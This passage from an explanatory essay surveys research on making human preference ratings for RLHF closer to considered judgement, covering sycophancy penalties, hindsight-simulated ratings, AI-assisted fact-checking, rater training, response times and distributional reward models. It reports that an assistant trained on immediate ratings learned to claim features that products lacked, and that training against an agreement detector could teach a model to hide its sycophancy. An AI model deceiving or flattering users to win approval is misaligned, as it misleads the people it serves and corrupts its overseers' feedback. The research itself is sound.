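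Other rewards can offset those biases if they measure something the raters miss. Wen and colleagues' reward for correctness did this, but it needed questions with known answers. An extra reward can also add a bias, as OpenAI suspects the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did in the GPT-4o update.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose penalising the model whenever it agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing agreement, which would be 0.2 points in the earlier example. They haven't trained a model with this penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The method needs software that can detect agreement, even when a reply only implies it. Training against that detector could lead the model to agree in ways the detector misses.

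## Whether better ways of asking bring ratings closer to considered judgement

Penalties and extra rewards address errors already in the ratings. A developer can also prevent some errors by changing how it asks for ratings. The right change depends on the cause of the error. The developer can supply facts that raters lack, or let raters say they have no preference.

### Rating after the outcome

Shoppers usually rate an assistant's advice before they know whether the purchase was any good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when shoppers rate it after finding out. The researchers simulated the consequences because letting real people make bad purchases would be slow and hard to justify.

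The assistant could see the price and eight features of each of three products, but shoppers had to ask about them. Each shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution. A larger language model played the shopper, decided whether to buy, and judged which of two assistants had served it better. In the ordinary version, it judged straight after the conversation. In the hindsight version, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement. The training used no human ratings.

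The researchers scored each purchase separately. A product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the best possible result was 1. These are the results for a small model, Llama 2 7B, tuned with PPO, with the simulated shopper's satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction | Value of the purchase |
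| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The assistant trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim features that the products lacked.

Two hundred people then tried assistants based on a newer model, Llama 3 8B. At first they rated the ordinary assistant 3.74 out of 5 and the hindsight-trained one 3.69. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the ordinary assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's was nearly unchanged at 3.71. The regret rate, measured by whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the ordinary assistant and 23% for the hindsight-trained one. First ratings also correlated with the value of people's purchases for the hindsight-trained assistant, but showed no clear correlation for the ordinary one.

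Participants shopped for a requirement the researchers had given them, with prewritten replies and none of their own money at stake. The experiment shows that people rate an assistant lower after learning that it misled them, but not whether someone who thought they wanted 8K would still care about it after a month with the television.

A simulator can be useful even if it makes mistakes. Suppose none of the products has 8K resolution. An honest assistant says so, and the shopper buys nothing and scores 0. A dishonest one claims that a product has it, and the shopper buys the product. If the simulator wrongly reports a success (+1) with probability $e$, the dishonest assistant's average score is

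$$e - (1-e) = 2e - 1$$

With $e = 0.2$ this is −0.6, so honesty is still the better strategy. But $e$ must not depend on what the assistant said. Liang and colleagues point out that a developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The developer can't do the same for a real shopper, who bases the forecast on what the assistant said.

Keeping the simulator separate prevents the assistant from swaying its predictions, but the assistant can still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an expensive brand never breaks, hindsight ratings will favour that brand. Predicting how someone's sister will react to an apology is also harder than checking a product's resolution, and the simulator may make the same errors as the assistant when predicting such reactions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences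 with several stages may need a more elaborate method. Simulation has an advantage over waiting for real outcomes because it can show a rater a consequence that a real user would never discover.

### Help with checking facts

An AI assistant can help raters check claims, but they may believe whatever it concludes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from replies by Gemini models. Online workers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their answers with labels from high-quality raters.

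An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, and individual workers 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, though, workers did better than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). The researchers concentrated on these sentences and gave different groups of workers different parts of the AI's output:

| What workers saw | Accuracy where the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
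| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Only the search results with quotations clearly improved workers' overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing workers two opposing arguments made no clear difference whether the AI was right or wrong, perhaps because workers ignored both arguments.

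In a later round, workers with more practice were right 82.7% of the time on the full set without help. Search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and adding the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

The best overall result, 91.3%, came from using the AI's verdict where it was confident and the majority verdict of assisted workers elsewhere. Without assistance, the same method reached 89.3% with workers from the first round and 90.3% with the more practised workers, so practice may explain part of the gain.

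Written critiques are another form of help. In a 2024 study cited by Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find errors, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Jain and colleagues also cite evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they have to give their own answer first. A developer could easily adopt that rule, which would also provide a record of what the rater thought before seeing the AI's advice.

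### Clearer questions and trained raters

Some raters have the facts but interpret the criteria differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Asking them again won't reveal this difference, because each may be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they read the criteria and testing statistically whether different groups respond differently to the same item.

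In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to get raters to judge by the criterion that the training method assumes. A rater comparing two video clips could judge either the outcome or the decision that led to it. For example, someone who wins the lottery has had a good outcome but may have made a poor decision in buying the ticket. If the training method assumes the wrong criterion, the reward model will learn the wrong reward.

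Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and then compared short routes. One group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" Others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In separate experiments, the researchers displayed the relevant score beside each route or taught people to calculate it. They then measured how well the intended standard predicted people's choices:

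| Change | Towards judging outcomes | Towards judging decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displaying the score | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training in the same game | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training in a different game | Clear shift | No shift |
| Rewording the question | Small shift | Could be chance |

The groups in the first row had about 40 people each, but those in the other rows had only nine or ten, so one unusual participant could have noticeably affected those results. Participants who trained on decisions in one game and then switched to another reported more trouble concentrating, which may explain why the training didn't carry over.

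Rewording a question can also shift people's judgements in an unintended direction. In a version of the game with unpredictable tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly shifted them towards judging the quality of decisions. Even when people trained to judge outcomes did so more consistently, the reward models trained on their choices performed comparatively poorly. A developer therefore can't assume that ratings are better because they fit its model better.

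The distinction between outcomes and decisions mostly disappears when someone judges a single chatbot reply. It could matter more in long conversations, where a good final answer may follow several careless ones.

Raters' beliefs about the model can also change what they choose. For example, a fast route along a cliff is best for a skilled driver but dangerous for a clumsy one. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues showed people a video of a self-driving car either driving well or crashing. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster option and a more cautious one. Those who had seen the crash were more likely to favour the cautious option.

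The analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would lean further towards caution about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed clearly from people who had seen no video.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a model's known limits. Their simulations partly support this. When a simulated agent often moved at random, raters who knew this produced a better agent than raters who assumed it was perfect. But when the agent's moves were only slightly random, raters who wrongly assumed it was perfect did better. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be telling raters that it often gets drug doses wrong, so that they hesitate to reward it for volunteering one.

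### Scores or comparisons

Most developers ask for comparisons rather than scores because they expect comparisons to be more reliable. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students rate the same 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's early data in both ways, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 and, at another time, choosing the better reply or "None".

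Students agreed with each other about equally on which reply was better whether they compared replies directly (kappa 0.40) or the researchers worked out the preference from their scores (kappa 0.38). However, the same student's scores and choices matched only 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases one method showed a preference and the other didn't, and in 12% the two methods favoured opposite replies.

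Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the two methods measure somewhat different things. But nobody repeated either method, so ordinary inconsistency, like that in the study of people's own ChatGPT queries, could explain much of the mismatch. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, and clearer instructions might have brought the two methods' results closer together.

### When a preference is weak or absent

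The students chose "None" for 20% of comparisons. If they had been forced to choose, those answers would have gone into the data as preferences. A reward model can treat "None" as half a vote for each reply, which gives this loss for a score gap of $d$:

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss is lowest when $d = 0$, so training pulls the two scores together.

In the earlier example of 100 raters, 28 prefer B, 18 prefer A, and most of the 54 without an opinion choose A because it is longer, so A wins with 64 votes. If those 54 choose "None" and their votes are split evenly, B leads by 55 to 45. This works only if people use the option honestly. A tired rater may also choose "None" to avoid reading two long replies, and Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't compare their results with a version without the option.

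A scale for strength of preference keeps more information. In training, the developer can require a larger gap for a strong preference by subtracting a margin $m$:

$$L = -\log\sigma(d - m)$$

When the scores of two responses differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 for a slight preference with no margin and 0.69 for a strong preference with a margin of 1, so training pushes the scores in the second pair further apart. Meta used margins this way for Llama 2 in 2023 but dropped them for Llama 3, reporting that the benefit shrank as data grew. Raters may also use the scale differently, so one person's "much better" could be another's "slightly better".

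Repeating questions can show how many preferences are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency between raters, so a developer can't screen for it with a questionnaire. They suggest repeating a small subset of items. If a company repeats 500 comparisons and people give the same answer 68% of the time, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to compare two sets of instructions. But if 100 raters each did five of the repeats, the standard error for any one rater would be 21 points, far too large to decide whose ratings deserve less weight.

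Down-weighting multiplies each record's loss by a number between 0 and 1, so that doubtful ratings affect training less. It needs a good measure of doubt, and consistency is not enough, because a rater who always picks the longer reply is perfectly consistent and would get full weight. Nobody has yet shown that weighting by these consistency checks improves a reward model.

Response time might reveal weak preferences without extra questions. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard psychological model in which evidence builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one option. In this model the chance of choosing A follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and the average decision time is

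$$\frac{\tanh(d/2)}{2d}$$

in arbitrary units. As $d$ approaches zero, this rises to 0.25. If firm preferences have a gap of 5, the earlier ways of getting 73 votes out of 100 now look different:

| What the raters are like | Average decision time |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone leans mildly to A | 0.23 |
| 73% firmly want A, 27% firmly want B | 0.10 |
| 46% always choose A, 54% toss a coin | 0.18 |

The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a reward model can't always adapt to new kinds of rater from choices alone, but can if it also has response times. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to use response times to estimate a population's average preference from anonymous raters. It recommends that developers record response times, which standard datasets for language models leave out.

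Real raters also have to read the replies, and reading may take far longer than deciding. A bored rater who clicks at random after four seconds would appear to have a very firm preference. Response times are therefore more promising for short, familiar comparisons than for long replies, such as two pages of legal advice.

### Predicting a range of ratings

When people have firm but conflicting preferences, a better question won't make them agree, yet an ordinary reward model gives each reply a single score. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a distribution of scores for each reply instead. They argued, as Dsouza and Kovatchev note, that pooling ratings can favour the majority and ignore minority preferences.

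In one version, each reply has an average score $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. Training adjusts the averages and spreads together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose a user makes a risky request, and half the raters would score a full answer at 8, half would score it at 0, and all would score a polite refusal at 3. Half the raters prefer each reply, so an ordinary reward model treats the two as equal. The full answer has the higher average, 4 against 3. But a cautious developer might compare the scores from the least satisfied tenth of raters, which favour the refusal, 3 against 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious rule of this kind on Anthropic's data,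 which mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. It made the reward models less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

A wide spread of ratings doesn't always mean real disagreement, since raters who answer at random can also produce one. The developer also has to decide how cautious to be. Always protecting the least satisfied tenth of raters would give a small group something close to a veto, which might be reasonable for dangerous advice but far too cautious for jokes.

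### More time to think

Considered judgement takes time, so slowing raters down might bring their ratings closer to it, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Discussion helped OpenAI's researchers agree about summaries, but it adds information and social pressure as well as time. In the kidney study, slower participants were slightly less consistent.

Giving raters more time may also make their ratings worse if it lengthens their shifts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that workload, breaks and material seen earlier could change how someone rates, which could lead developers to mistake fatigue for preference. Preference datasets often include timestamps but not these other details. Recording them would at least show whether ratings change towards the end of a shift.

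A direct test would randomly assign raters to answer immediately, wait five minutes, or spend five minutes checking the replies. If only the last group became better at spotting errors, the benefit would come from checking, not delay. For questions of taste, the researcher could ask everyone again a month later and see which group's answers had changed least. Stability would be only partial evidence of considered judgement, because a person can keep a view they would drop after hearing one good objection.

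### Informing raters or steering them

Each of these remedies gives the developer more influence over the answer, because someone has to choose which facts a rater sees, which consequences a simulator includes and what counts as a mistake in rater training. Ratings may then look more considered because the raters have learned what the developer wants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could compare people's choices with the known scoring rules of their game, but there is no comparable standard for checking what someone wants from a chatbot.

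Steering raters is sometimes reasonable. A company that hires people to apply its safety policy can train them until they apply it correctly, but it would be misleading to then describe their ratings as what the public prefers.

For questions of fact, a researcher can test whether help informs raters or steers them by making some of it wrong and checking whether their answers follow the evidence or repeat the error. Jain and colleagues did roughly this when they separated the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Without the wrong ones, a persuasive verdict would have looked like the best form of help.

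For questions of value, two teams with opposing views could each train a group of raters. Suppose half of untrained raters prefer the longer of two medical explanations. One team favours brevity and the other favours detail, and both teach their raters to look for omissions and padding:

| | Prefer the longer explanation after training by the brevity team | After training by the detail team |
| --- | --- | --- |
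| Training mostly informs | 70% | 70% |
| Training mostly steers | 30% | 70% |

If the groups' ratings converge, the training has probably helped them notice something in the explanations, although both teams could share a bias. The researcher could also include pairs that the training shouldn't affect, such as two equally accurate poems. If raters who learned to check medical claims start preferring plainer poems, the training has also changed their taste in writing.

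Another test is whether people still approve later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" as how far a person still supports what happened when they look back on it. The result depends on when they are asked, and raters' training may also have shaped their later judgement. A researcher could reduce this problem by telling raters exactly how the training had changed their answers, showing them the best case against it and letting them rate again without help. Some would probably return to their original choice, and the developer would then have to explain why it was still training the model on the changed one.
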